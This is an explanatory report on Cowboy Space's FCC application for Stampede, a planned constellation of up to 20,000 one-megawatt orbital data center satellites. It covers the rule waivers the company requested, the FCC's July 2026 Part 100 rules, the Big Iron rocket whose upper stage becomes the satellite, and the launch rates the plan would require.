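# Cowboy Space's FCC application for 20,000 data centers in orbit

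## Cowboy Space and the idea of data centers in orbit

Cowboy Space Corporation is a startup in San Carlos, California, that plans to run data centers on satellites. In May 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of American satellites and reviews their debris plans, for permission to launch and operate up to 20,000 of them under the name Stampede. (The FCC dates the application May 11; trade reports say May 14.) The FCC's public notice of June 12, *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), announced the request, which means only that the request had passed an initial review. In September the agency asked how big the satellites are, as SatNews reported in *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). The FCC had not published a decision on Stampede by early December 2026. The company has no finished rocket. SatNews noted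 in May that the company had told the FCC its satellite design is also unfinished and will need a license modification before service begins. It has launched one satellite, a small one that tests sending power by laser.

### Chips, power and the wait for the grid

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, built mainly to run computers for customers on power from its own solar panels. The reasons for wanting one begin with how much power AI data centers use on the ground. These buildings are filled with GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Cowboy Space plans to put 792 GPUs on a satellite with one megawatt (a million watts) of computing hardware. That is about 1,260 watts for each GPU and its share of memory and networking, roughly what a small electric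 heater draws.

Like a heater, a chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the building that houses the chips needs fans, pumps and chillers to remove it. The building also needs fast connections, both to customers elsewhere and between chips, because chips that work together on one model constantly swap intermediate results.

Power now takes the longest to get of the items on this list. The developer of a new site has to ask the local utility for a connection, and the utility may first have to study the load, strengthen its lines and build a substation. In slides for meetings at the FCC in June, Yaffe (2026), the chief operating officer and chief legal officer of Cowboy Space, said the average wait for a new 50-megawatt data center is years long. Nick Warfield of SatNews, an outsider who has doubts about the cooling, agrees that the queues "really are years deep." Broadband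 Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) also mentions lawsuits, fights over land and local opposition as obstacles.

Several companies have drawn the same conclusion from this. Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, wrote to the FCC of "severe roadblocks to efforts to scale on the ground," as quoted in ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors, adds cooling to the argument, presenting "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" as the two resources its satellites would use. Radiative cooling means shedding heat as infrared light from a surface called a radiator. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so this is the only way to lose it continuously without ejecting material.

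### An orbit that follows the sunset

How much solar energy a data center in space can collect depends on its orbit. A satellite at an altitude of 550 kilometers circles the Earth every 96 minutes and spends 35 of them in Earth's shadow, according to Undecided's *Why Space Based Solar Isn't Entirely Stupid*. Its computers would have to run on batteries or shut down for more than a third of each orbit.

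Cowboy Space wants a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit instead, at 700 to 1,000 kilometers. The border between the day side and the night side of the Earth is a ring around the planet. A satellite that travels along this ring, passing close to both poles, has the Sun off to one side the whole time and seldom goes behind the Earth. Keeping it there takes a trick. As the Earth moves around the Sun, the ring turns too, by a full circle a year or just under one degree a day, whereas the plane of an orbit around a perfectly round planet would stay fixed against the stars. But the Earth is slightly thicker at the equator, and the pull of that bulge makes a tilted orbit swivel. For a circular orbit the rate is

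dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

Here J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's radius at the equator, a is the satellite's distance from the Earth's center, n is its angular speed and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. For the orbit to swivel 0.986 degrees a day and match the Sun, the inclination has to be about 98.2 degrees at an altitude of 700 kilometers and 99.5 degrees at 1,000. Such an orbit misses the poles by eight or nine degrees and runs slightly against the Earth's rotation.

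The sunlight is still not quite constant. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, the orbit does not stay lined up with the boundary between day and night, and around one of the two solstices the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each lap. At 700 kilometers, the geometry implies about twelve weeks of eclipses a year, lasting up to 19 minutes in each 99-minute lap. At 1,000 kilometers, it implies about eight weeks of eclipses, lasting at most 13 minutes. Over a year, the satellite spends roughly 3 percent of its time in shadow at the lower altitude and about half that at the higher one, far less than the third of every lap that a satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend there.

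The orbit itself is well established. In January 2026, a single SpaceX flight delivered 40 spacecraft to orbits of this kind, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA astrophysics, commercial satellites launch on SpaceX rideshare mission*.

### From Aetherflux to Cowboy Space

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, left that company in March 2024 and founded Aetherflux the same year. Aetherflux originally planned to collect solar power in space and send it to Earth. Older schemes for this rely on microwaves, but Aetherflux chose infrared lasers on small satellites in low orbit, with batteries to keep the beam going through the Earth's shadow. Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M* describes the $50 million that investors put in during the spring of 2025 as the company's first outside money. The purpose at that point was still to supply power to the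 ground.

On May 11, 2026, the company announced a new name, a new line of business and a $275 million Series B, its second large round of venture funding, at a valuation of $2 billion. Index Ventures led the round, and the other backers include Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and SAIC. Bhatt explained the change of direction in SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. He called the laser mission "a building block" and said that in the long run the company plans to use more of the power for AI computing in space than it sends to Earth. This makes physical sense because beaming power down requires converting electricity into light and back, which loses energy at each step, and clouds can block the beam. If the computers sit next to the solar panels, only data has to travel between orbit and the ground.

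The company also decided to build its own rocket, Big Iron, whose upper stage would stay in orbit and become the data center. Bhatt told Payload that a company needs its own rocket if it wants scale and some control over its costs. He said the name "captures the scale of ambition that we've got."

Cowboy Space has probably raised $365 million to date, the figure Yaffe gave the FCC. Bhatt gave SpaceNews about the same figure. In an August profile of Yaffe, SatNews put total disclosed equity at roughly $325 million, which is the sum of the two big rounds. Komo's *Cowboy Space (formerly Aetherflux)*, a page that collects funding data, also lists about $10 million from Bhatt at the start and a further $30 million in 2025. These bring the total to $365 million, so the SatNews figure is probably incomplete.

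According to Yaffe, the company had about 45 employees in June and had built a laser with a beam of more than 1.3 kilowatts, tested GPUs in its own lab and bought machinery for making solar cells. Boyle (2026) reports in *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* that the company has since leased a plant of 291,035 square feet (about 27,000 square meters) in Kent, near Seattle, to produce the data center spacecraft. It has also launched its first satellite, Reason-1. Cowboy Space's launch announcement described the mission as a demonstration of beaming laser power from orbit to a receiver on the ground, so what the company has flown so far has more to do with its earlier power-beaming business than with data centers.

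The first GPUs are due to fly in the first half of 2027, on a test mission that will run them intermittently and record how radiation affects them. A full test firing of the rocket engine should follow that summer. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives late 2028 as the target for the rocket's debut.

### The company's case, and where it is thin

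In the application, the company describes its idea as "putting the silicon next to the sunlight," a phrase that Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* picked out. Yaffe's slides fill in the argument. A data center in orbit needs no land or buildings for its operation and no place in the grid queue. The Sun shines on it almost without a break, there is no weather, and there is no yearly energy bill. Failures of the grid on the ground cannot touch it. And it is quick: Yaffe sets "weeks" to operation in orbit against "years" on Earth. He also gives the FCC an idea of the prize, $6.7 trillion in spending on data center infrastructure through 2030, next to a satellite internet market of $8 billion in 2025. (The first is a sum over several years and the second looks like one year's sales, so the gap is smaller than it seems, though still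 very large.)

Some of these claims are hard to dispute, such as the point that a data center in orbit can operate without waiting for a substation to be built. Others need qualifications that the slides leave out. Sunlight is free, but the company still has to pay for the solar panels and the rocket that launches them. It also needs a factory and a launch pad on the ground, even if the data centers themselves take up no land.

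The company's case depends mostly on speed, but Yaffe starts timing the ground and orbital options at different stages. He counts a ground data center's time from site selection through design, permitting, construction and testing. His count for orbit begins on the assembly line, when workers fit GPUs into an upper stage, by which point the rocket must have been developed, the factory and pad built, and the licenses obtained. On the company's own schedule, the first megawatt reaches orbit about two and a half years after it announced the plan. "Weeks" could become true of a later satellite, once the production line is running, but each launch adds only one megawatt. Matching the 50-megawatt site in Yaffe's own example would therefore take fifty launches, and the time needed would depend on how often the rocket flies.

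The company told the FCC, however, that it can start commercial service with a single satellite and add more as demand grows, whereas a finished building without a grid connection earns nothing. That is an advantage if customers have work that fits on one satellite. Broadband Breakfast cites a report by the real estate firm JLL, according to which the prospects of orbital data centers depend on which kinds of work come to dominate demand. Analysts quoted there expect energy-heavy jobs that don't need an immediate response to run in orbit, and jobs that do to stay on the ground.

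### One megawatt, small and large

On the ground, a one-megawatt facility is a micro data center. It has a fiftieth of the power capacity of the site in Yaffe's example, and nobody would wait years to build just one.

One megawatt is an enormous amount of power for a satellite. Orbital, a Los Angeles startup with a competing plan, intends to fly 100-kilowatt satellites, which would still span about 100 meters according to Electronics360 (2026). The Stampede satellite that Cowboy Space showed in October is 132 meters long and 73 meters wide, larger than a soccer field, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). The hardware flown so far is far more modest. In November 2025, Payload reported the launch of Starcloud's first satellite, which carried one Nvidia GPU, compared with the 792 that Cowboy Space wants on each of its satellites.

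The applications now before the FCC also differ in whether they propose a few large satellites or many small ones. SpaceX applied first, in January 2026, for up to one million satellites. Starcloud (2026) followed in February, Blue Origin in March, Cowboy Space in May and Orbital in June. If every Stampede satellite delivers its megawatt, the full system will provide 20 gigawatts. The last column of the table shows how much power each satellite in the other systems would have to deliver for its system to reach the same total.

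| Applicant | Satellites (up to) | Applied in 2026 | Power per satellite needed to reach 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | January | 20 kW |
| Orbital | 100,000 | June | 200 kW |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | February | 227 kW |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | March | 388 kW |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | May | 1,000 kW |

Stampede is the smallest of the five plans by number of satellites, although Warfield, in SatNews, called it the largest orbital data center plan "anyone has put on paper." Three of the larger requests were already at the FCC when that article came out. Stampede ranks higher by power, with a total of 20 gigawatts, twice that of Orbital's 100,000 satellites at 100 kilowatts each. But SpaceX would need only 20 kilowatts per satellite to match that total, a fifth of what Orbital plans. SpaceX is also the only one of the five with FCC permission, which the Associated Press' *FCC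 says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reported in late November.

Stampede is the smallest of the five, but it would still more than double the number of satellites in orbit, which was about 17,000 in July 2026. SpaceX first received approval for its Starlink internet satellites in 2018 and, as Earthjustice notes in a petition about orbital data centers, had launched just over 10,000 of them by 2026. Cowboy Space is asking for 20,000, each with as much power as a small building.

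These figures are upper limits, though, and a company doesn't need much money to propose a high one. Orbital was five months old and had raised $5 million when it asked for 100,000 satellites. Cowboy Space, which has raised about $365 million, asked for 20,000.

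## What the application asks for and which rules it wants waived

Cowboy Space's application is FCC file SAT-LOA-20260323-00135, call sign S00851. LOA stands for launch and operating authority, which is permission to put the satellites in orbit and use their radios. According to New Space Economy (2026), a website about the space business, the application consists of a narrative making the legal case, a Technical Annex, an ownership exhibit, and Schedule S, the FCC's standard form for orbits, frequencies and antennas. SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* reports that Bhatt and his affiliates hold about 65 percent of the voting stock.

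The FCC notice gives the filing date as May 11, while the trade press reported May 14, which may be the day the documents became public. The file number contains a third date, March 23, probably the day Cowboy Space opened a draft in the FCC's online system. The same notice lists a request from the satellite company Muon Space with a similar gap between the date in its file number, May 19, and its filing date, June 4. If this reading is right, Cowboy Space began the paperwork seven weeks before it announced its new name.

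### Twenty thousand satellites and a backup radio

The company chose orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers partly to reduce overlap with other large constellations planned for sun-synchronous orbits, according to New Space Economy. In Schedule S, the company entered four representative satellites in four orbital planes, all between 830 and 860 kilometers, with an estimated life of five years. The form therefore covers only 30 kilometers of the 300-kilometer range requested, and the other exhibits have to cover the rest.

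Because each satellite has a five-year life, Cowboy Space would have to replace a fifth of the completed system, or 4,000 satellites, every year and bring down as many old ones. Each satellite is the upper stage of its own rocket, so the replacements would take about eleven launches a day.

Stampede would carry nearly all its traffic by laser, both customers' data and the commands that steer the satellites. The beams would run between satellites and down to the ground, and possibly to other companies' satellites under separate permission. (Via Satellite wrote at one point that the system will not use links between satellites. That must be a slip, since the same article describes such links, and so do Yaffe's slides.)

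This puts the FCC in an odd position, because its satellite licenses are for radio equipment. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order that rewrites its satellite rules, explains that "space station" generally means the radio equipment on a satellite, not the satellite itself. Stampede consists almost entirely of computers, solar panels, radiators and lasers, but the license formally covers a radio, which the company hopes to use rarely.

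For that radio, Cowboy Space asks for 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz from satellite to ground and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz from ground to satellite. Both ranges are in the Ka-band, which many communications satellites use. The radio would carry only telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C), the traffic that monitors and steers a satellite. The company would use it just after launch, while raising and lowering orbits, and in emergencies when the lasers do not work. Each channel would be 1 to 10 megahertz wide, or at most 2 percent of a 500-megahertz band. Cowboy Space accepts that it would have to avoid interfering with the band's other users and tolerate any interference from them. The Technical Annex includes calculations for altitudes of 700 and 1,000 kilometers, meant to show that the signal reaching the ground would stay within the FCC's limits.

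At full size, though, the constellation would probably use radio all the time. Eleven satellites would go up and eleven would come down each day, so some would always be in a phase for which the company wants radio. In an emergency, radio could also be the only way to steer a very large satellite, and the company has no right to protection from interference on those frequencies.

### A license before a design

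Each satellite would have a mass of 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms, according to published company specifications cited by SatNews (2026). SpaceNews reported that the application itself gives few details about the satellites because the company plans to finish the design later and have the license modified to match.

Because the design is missing, the application gives no final brightness figures, although the company promises to make its satellites less reflective. The company also commits to the FCC's debris limits without providing the final hardware data needed to check compliance. The application leaves out the rocket, which is mainly a matter for the Federal Aviation Administration. It also doesn't cover the company's separate constellation for beaming power to Earth, though it reports progress on that project. The company had not yet applied for that constellation in May.

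New Space Economy points out that getting a license early can help a startup raise capital and coordinate with other operators, but that regulators then have less information for judging the risks. The planned modification would let the FCC review the design again. By then, however, the company would have a license for 20,000 satellites, and perhaps a factory and customers, which would make it harder for the FCC to reject the design.

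### Seven waivers

Cowboy Space wants the FCC to waive seven rules. Six are in Part 25, the FCC's satellite rules, and the seventh is the agency's table of frequency allocations. When Yaffe met FCC officials in June, his slides listed only the requests on processing rounds, milestones and the surety bond. Those requests involve four of the seven rules, and most of the dispute is about them.

**Processing rounds, sections 25.155(b) and 25.157(c).** When a company applies for frequencies for a constellation, the FCC can set a deadline for others to apply for the same frequencies and then consider all the applications together. This procedure, called a processing round, keeps the first company to file from shutting out the rest. Cowboy Space argues that it doesn't need a round because its radio use is too small to shut anyone out. SpaceX argued in its own application that waiting for a round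 would delay services "with no offsetting benefit," and Starcloud made the same argument.

The argument is fairly strong for a single system, because a company that gives up protection from interference is not asking for a share of the band. But several companies are making the argument at once, and their frequencies overlap. A notice by the FCC (2026) shows that SpaceX requested the same 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for its uplink and a downlink band that includes all of Cowboy Space's. One backup radio may be negligible, but the FCC also has to consider what happens when several very large constellations use the same frequencies without protection.

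Under the FCC's milestone rule, section 25.164(b), a licensee must have half its satellites in orbit within six years and all of them within nine. If it misses the six-year milestone, the FCC caps the license at the number of satellites it has deployed. The rule is meant to prevent warehousing, which means holding scarce frequencies without using them. Cowboy Space replies that it will use hardly any frequencies. It wants to add satellites as demand grows, "rather than artificially forcing deployment based on a regulatory mandate," according to the application as quoted by Via Satellite.

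Cowboy Space needs this waiver because it has no realistic prospect of meeting the six-year milestone for the full system, even if Big Iron is ready on time. If the company got a license at the end of 2026 and began launching at the end of 2028, it would have four years to put up 10,000 satellites. At one satellite per launch, that is 2,500 launches a year, or almost seven a day. SpaceX took about twice as long to launch a similar number of Starlink satellites, with dozens on each rocket. Cowboy Space could have applied for fewer satellites but instead asked for the full number without the deadline.

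**Surety bond, section 25.165.** This rule requires a licensee to have a financial guarantor promise payment to the government if the licensee misses its milestones for building the system. In asking for a waiver, Cowboy Space again argues that the rule exists to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. The bond is the part of the framework that costs a company money at the start.

**Frequency placement, sections 2.106(a) and 25.202(g)(1).** The table in section 2.106 sets out which services may use each band. Section 25.202(g)(1) generally places TT&C signals at the edges of a band, leaving the middle for an operator's main traffic. Cowboy Space wants to be able to move its narrow channels around inside the two bands to work around other operators. This seems reasonable, because Stampede would have no main radio traffic to put in the middle. The bands' other users, including satellite communications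 networks and, under a footnote to the table, federal systems, still need protection. For that, the company relies on coordination and its promise not to interfere.

Section 25.114(a)(1) governs what an applicant must enter on the standard forms. Cowboy Space says it has to use attachments because Schedule S and the FCC's software cannot capture all the technical details of Stampede. A form designed for radio systems may well lack suitable fields for a one-megawatt computer. But attachments cannot supply the final size of the satellites, which the company does not yet know.

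### Scarce frequencies and scarce orbits

The company argues that it should get the main waivers because the FCC wrote these rules to stop companies from hoarding spectrum, and Stampede would use very little of it. That is a fair account of the rules, and Starcloud describes their purpose in the same way. The claim about low spectrum use is true of each channel, but a system of this size would need its backup radio all the time.

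Stampede would take up a lot of room in orbit. The Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space safe and usable, raises this objection in *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), filed on July 10. It writes that existing rules focus on radio interference and may not deal adequately with physical congestion. A system that relies on lasers also falls partly outside the international process for coordinating satellite frequencies. Cowboy Space offers its use of lasers as a reason for lighter treatment, but it also removes one of the occasions on which other countries would normally examine the plan.

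The foundation asks the FCC to deny or defer all the waivers, including the one for Schedule S, until the company has supplied enough technical detail to assess the risks of the full system. It adds that Cowboy Space has never operated a constellation of any size, and that a decision here will set an example for other countries. It suggests that the FCC approve the 20,000 satellites in stages rather than under a single license, with performance targets to meet before each expansion. It also wants the FCC to open a general inquiry into very large constellations, with help from other agencies. The foundation concedes that some of its concerns, such as the effect of mass reentries on the atmosphere, may not fall clearly within the FCC's authority.

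Cowboy Space has answered all its critics in a single reply, called a consolidated opposition. CSE, a group that campaigns on the space environment, then wrote a rejoinder, which is on the same list of statements as its *FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites* (2026).

The old rules would only partly protect the orbits, even if the FCC enforced them. An FCC license does not make an orbit anyone's property, but it does affect other operators' plans. A company that wants to use a dawn-dusk orbit at 850 kilometers would have to plan for up to 20,000 large satellites that might or might not be launched. The milestone rule limits this uncertainty because permission for unlaunched satellites eventually lapses. If the FCC waives the rule without replacing it, that permission could last much longer. The FCC wrote the rule because of spectrum, but in this way it also prevents companies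 from hoarding orbits.

But a milestone also pushes a company to launch. Cowboy Space would have to put up 10,000 satellites of a new kind within six years or lose its right to the remainder, and someone worried about collisions has little reason to want that. Granting permission in stages would address the collision risk better. It would also fit the company's own account of its business. If one satellite is enough to begin commercial service, the company could start with a license for a few dozen or a few hundred. It would lose the assurance that it can go on to 20,000, and that assurance is probably valuable when it talks to investors.

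New Space Economy expects the outcome to depend on whether the FCC sees Stampede mainly as a computing network that uses little spectrum or as a large physical presence in busy orbits. Both descriptions are accurate, but the rules at issue deal almost entirely with spectrum use.

### What the July 2026 rules change

While the application was pending, the FCC changed the rules that Cowboy Space wants waived. On July 22, 2026, it adopted a new Part 100, which will replace Part 25 when it takes effect. The new rules keep bonds and the strictest milestones for operators that want a protected place in a processing round. The FCC reasons that such a place is valuable and so attracts speculative applications.

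| | Part 25 | Part 100, in a processing round | Part 100, outside a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a system gets there | The FCC decides whether to open a round | The applicant opts in; a window opens every year from January 1 to October 31 | The applicant does not opt in and must operate compatibly with existing and future systems |
| Surety bond | Required | $10 million, falling to zero at 90% deployment | None |
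| Milestones | Half in six years, all in nine | Half in six years, all in nine | Those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which are less strict |
| If half is not in orbit after six years | The FCC caps the license at the satellites deployed | The system moves to the round of the year in which it missed the milestone | This milestone does not apply |

The last column is close to what Cowboy Space is requesting. The company wants no protected status, and Part 100 requires neither a processing round nor a bond for systems without it. The new rules would still impose milestones, from which the company asked to be exempt. The FCC has therefore accepted much of the industry's argument about spectrum as a general principle. SpaceX's authorization also suggests a move toward later deadlines. Aviation Week reports that it requires the first satellites to be deployed by 2033, while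 Part 25 would have required half of the system by 2032.

A company that did want a place in a processing round would have to post the $10 million bond within 30 days of getting its license. That is less than 3 percent of what Cowboy Space has raised, but twice what Orbital had when it applied.

The new rules also remove some smaller obstacles. An applicant that needs to submit information the official forms have no room for may attach it as exhibits without a waiver, provided it files them at the same time as the forms. The rules also make it easier to authorize telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C) while satellites are raising their orbits.

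The change in how the FCC reviews applications may matter more to the Secure World Foundation than any of this. The FCC will presume that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, an approach it calls "default to yes." A waiver request is one trigger for closer review. An application like Stampede would need fewer waivers under Part 100, so opponents would have fewer grounds for demanding it. The need to coordinate with federal users of the band would still trigger closer review, but that coordination is again about radio.

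Part 100 also provides for conditional grants, under which the FCC approves a system but some matters must be settled before the company may deploy or operate it. The order lists three main uses: coordination with federal users, coordination with commercial users, and deferral of the orbital debris review. Deferral could suit Cowboy Space, which cannot give final debris figures for a satellite it has not finished designing. The foundation wants the technical facts settled before the FCC grants authority. A conditional grant could meet part of its concern if the condition prevented any launch until the debris review was complete, but the company would still have approval for the full number of satellites before that review.

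In the overview of its order, the FCC does not settle whether the new rules apply to pending applications filed under Part 25, such as Stampede's. It leaves the transition to its Space Bureau, with directions for particular matters. Companies that already hold licenses may switch to the new bonds and milestones, and those outside a processing round no longer need a bond.

If the FCC decides the case under Part 25, Cowboy Space will still need its waivers at the time of the decision. If the option to switch extends to licenses granted later, the company could drop the bond and the six-year milestone afterward, but only if it is outside a processing round. The waiver that keeps it out of a processing round could therefore give it most of what it wants from the other two waivers.

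## The rocket whose upper stage becomes the data center

Cowboy Space plans to launch every Stampede satellite on Big Iron, a rocket it is developing for this purpose. Most rockets that reach orbit have at least two stages. The first stage lifts the rocket through the lower atmosphere and drops away. The upper stage then accelerates the payload to orbital speed, about 7.4 kilometers a second at the altitudes Cowboy Space wants. An ordinary upper stage has no further use after it releases its satellite, so the operator either steers it into the atmosphere to burn up or leaves it in orbit as debris.

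Big Iron would fly the same way until release. Its first stage would land for reuse, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its upper stage would reach a dawn-dusk orbit with the computers already built in, unfold its solar wings and start operating. Nothing would separate from it because the stage and the data center are one vehicle, as Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* explains.

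The idea has precedents. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, was essentially the last stage of its rocket with instruments inside, as Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* notes. A closer parallel is Skylab, the space station that NASA launched in 1973. NASA first planned to fly it as a working rocket stage full of hydrogen and have astronauts fit out the empty tank in orbit. In 1969 the agency decided instead to launch the stage dry on a bigger rocket, with the equipment installed on the ground. Cowboy Space cannot launch its stage dry. The stage has to go up full of propellant with the computers already on board, and no astronauts will be there to fit it out in orbit.

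### Parts with two jobs

A conventional rocket and its satellite each have their own structure, tanks and plumbing. Cowboy Space wants some of its hardware to serve both the rocket and the satellite. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) gives three examples: the skin of the stage, the ammonia and the nitrogen.

During launch, the skin is part of the rocket's structure. In orbit it becomes the radiator, and coolant carries heat to it from the chips. Explaining the appeal to Woodburn, Yaffe said that a small satellite with GPUs launched on an ordinary rocket needs its own radiators, "so you're paying for that same metal twice." Whether the skin is big enough to shed a megawatt is a separate question.

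The coolant is ammonia, which the stage also uses as propellant. Ammonia is a proven coolant in space; the International Space Station pumps it through its external radiators. Its role as a propellant is less clear, because Woodburn's description does not cover the upper stage's main engine. The first stage burns methane. Ammonia can fuel a large engine, as it did in the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, but it delivers less push per kilogram than methane, so the ammonia may be meant for smaller thrusters that raise the orbit and steer.

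Either way, ammonia expelled through a nozzle is no longer available for cooling, so the satellite must keep some in reserve while the computers are running. Cooling and propulsion can share tanks and valves, but they can share the ammonia itself only at the end of the satellite's life, if the operator shuts down the computers and burns the coolant to leave orbit.

The nitrogen keeps the upper stage under pressure. As an engine drains a tank, gas has to fill the empty space, or the propellant stops flowing properly and the thin walls lose their stiffness. Many rockets carry helium for this. Cowboy Space would use nitrogen, then use the same gas to deploy the solar wings. Gas can do this by pushing pistons or stiffening inflatable booms. Nitrogen is cheap, but at the same pressure and temperature it weighs seven times as much as helium, which offsets some of the mass saved by using one gas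 for both jobs.

### What the design saves and what it costs

The rocket equation shows why the mass of an upper stage matters so much:

Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀ / m₁)

Δv is the speed the stage gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the stage and payload with full tanks, and m₁ is their mass with empty tanks. An upper stage that burns methane might have an exhaust speed of 3.6 kilometers a second and need to gain 6.5 kilometers a second. Then m₀ is about six times m₁, and every kilogram that reaches orbit takes about five kilograms of propellant in that stage alone. This is true whether the kilogram is part of a computer or an empty tank, so on an ordinary rocket each kilogram of upper stage displaces a kilogram of satellite.

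Cowboy Space saves the mass of the stage hardware that a separate satellite would have to duplicate. This is always less than the mass of the whole empty stage, because a data center doesn't need parts such as the main engine. Outside estimates put the empty upper stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 at around four tonnes, and a larger steel stage would weigh more. The possible saving is therefore several tonnes per launch, but the actual saving depends on how well the stage's skin radiates heat.

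The drawback is that every launch uses up an upper stage and its engine. Falcon 9, which launches most satellites today, also discards its upper stage, but Big Iron's design rules out the full reuse that other companies are pursuing. *Rolling their own* (Foust, 2026) reports that SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage at its launch site for the first time on November 14 but has not yet reflown one. The startup Stoke Space is developing a fully reusable rocket called Nova. An upper stage that returns to Earth needs a heat shield and a way to land, both of which reduce its payload. Big Iron needs neither, but its upper stages would have to be manufactured continuously. At full size, Stampede would need about 330 a month, roughly eight times the rate at which Boeing was building its 737 airliner in 2025.

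The double role also creates design conflicts. A liquid oxygen tank has to keep heat out, while a radiator has to release it. Rocket engineers make a stage as light as they safely can for a flight of minutes, but this one has to keep coolant flowing for five years where small debris can puncture a pipe. There is also a commercial conflict. Launch companies dislike changing a rocket that works, since any change can introduce a new way to fail, but data center operators want each new generation of chips. On Big Iron, new chips with a different weight or heat output could require changes to the rocket stage.

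Finally, the design ties the data center to one rocket. In the disclosures at the end of the slides for the FCC, Yaffe warned that without its own rocket the company would have to keep relying on other launch providers, with limited capacity and unfavorable costs. Stampede would also need a redesign before it could launch on another company's rocket, because the satellite is also Big Iron's upper stage.

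### The figures from May to October

Cowboy Space showed Big Iron in public on October 26, 2026, in Palo Alto. The rocket is to be 86 meters tall, 16 meters taller than a Falcon 9, and made of stainless steel. Its first stage has nine Clydesdale engines, which burn methane with liquid oxygen. Each produces 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds (12 million newtons), about 1.6 times the thrust of a Falcon 9.

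A rocket usually lifts off with 1.2 to 1.4 times as much thrust as weight, so Big Iron should weigh between 870 and 1,020 tonnes when full. The company wants to be able to move it by road, which limits its width. To hold that much methane and oxygen in a rocket of this height, the tanks would have to be about 4.5 meters across.

The satellite's details have been harder to determine than the rocket's because the company's published figures come from three different months and do not all describe the same thing.

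| | May 2026 (SatNews) | June 2026 (Yaffe) | October 2026 (Woodburn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Satellite of 20,000 to 25,000 kg | Not given | Rocket carries over 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit |
| Size | Not given | Solar wings of 60 m | 132 m by 73 m when deployed |
| Computers | Just under 800 GPUs | 792 GPUs | Five racks of Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Power | 1 MW | 1 MW | About 1 MW |

The payload quoted for the rocket unveiled in October is less than the mass of the satellite described in May, most likely because the October figure leaves out the upper stage. Launch companies normally quote what a rocket can carry on top of its upper stage, while the May figure is for the complete satellite, which includes the stage. The two figures agree if the empty stage weighs between 5 and 10 tonnes, which is reasonable for a steel stage of this size. The rocket's thrust is also consistent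 with the May figure. Falcon 9 weighs about 550 tonnes and can bring some 21 tonnes, counting its upper stage, to a lower orbit and still land its booster. A rocket approaching twice that weight should manage 20 to 25 tonnes to a higher orbit.

Alternatively, 15,000 kilograms may now be the mass of everything that reaches orbit. In that case, the satellite would have lost 25 to 40 percent of its mass since May while still supplying a megawatt, and the company would need to explain how. The satellite would have to supply up to 67 watts of computing power per kilogram, compared with 40 to 50 watts in the May design.

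The lengths are easier to reconcile. Two 60-meter wings, one on each side, account for 120 of the 132 meters. The other 12 meters could be the body and the structure that holds the wings away from it, so the span may not have changed since June. The 73-meter width was new. A rectangle with these dimensions has an area of about 9,600 square meters, but the solar cells might not fill all of it. Nexithon dates the FCC's letter asking for the satellite's dimensions to August 28, two months before the company showed these figures on stage.

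Five of Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin racks would not hold the 792 GPUs given in June. Each rack holds 72, so five hold 360, and 792 would fill exactly eleven. Counting the two chips inside each GPU separately gives 720, which is still too few. Either the racks for space are much denser than the standard ones, or the number of GPUs has fallen by more than half since June. The power figure doesn't settle which, since a megawatt is plausible for five of these racks.

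### Eleven launches a day

A constellation whose satellites wear out settles at a size that depends on only two numbers:

satellites in orbit = launches per year × satellites per launch × years of life

Each launch adds one satellite, and each satellite lasts five years, so keeping Stampede at its full size of 20,000 would take 4,000 launches a year, or about eleven a day. Building it up would be no easier. Even if the company could launch 4,000 times a year from the start, it would need five years to reach full size, and from then on every launch would replace an old satellite.

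The world made roughly 320 orbital launch attempts in 2025, about half of them Falcon 9 flights. The table shows the largest constellation that each launch rate could sustain.

| Launches a year | Comparable to | Satellites sustained | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One a month | 60 | 0.06 GW |
| 100 | | 500 | 0.5 GW |
| 165 | Falcon 9 in 2025 | 825 | 0.8 GW |
| 320 | All countries in 2025 | 1,600 | 1.6 GW |
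| 4,000 | | 20,000 | 20 GW |

At full size, Stampede needs more than twelve times as many launches a year as all the world's rockets made in 2025. A hundred launches a year would be a great success for a new rocket. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and did not pass that number until 2024. That rate would sustain one fortieth of the constellation, or half a gigawatt. This is still equal to ten of the 50-megawatt sites in Yaffe's example, so a business could exist at that scale, but it would be a different project from the one in the application.

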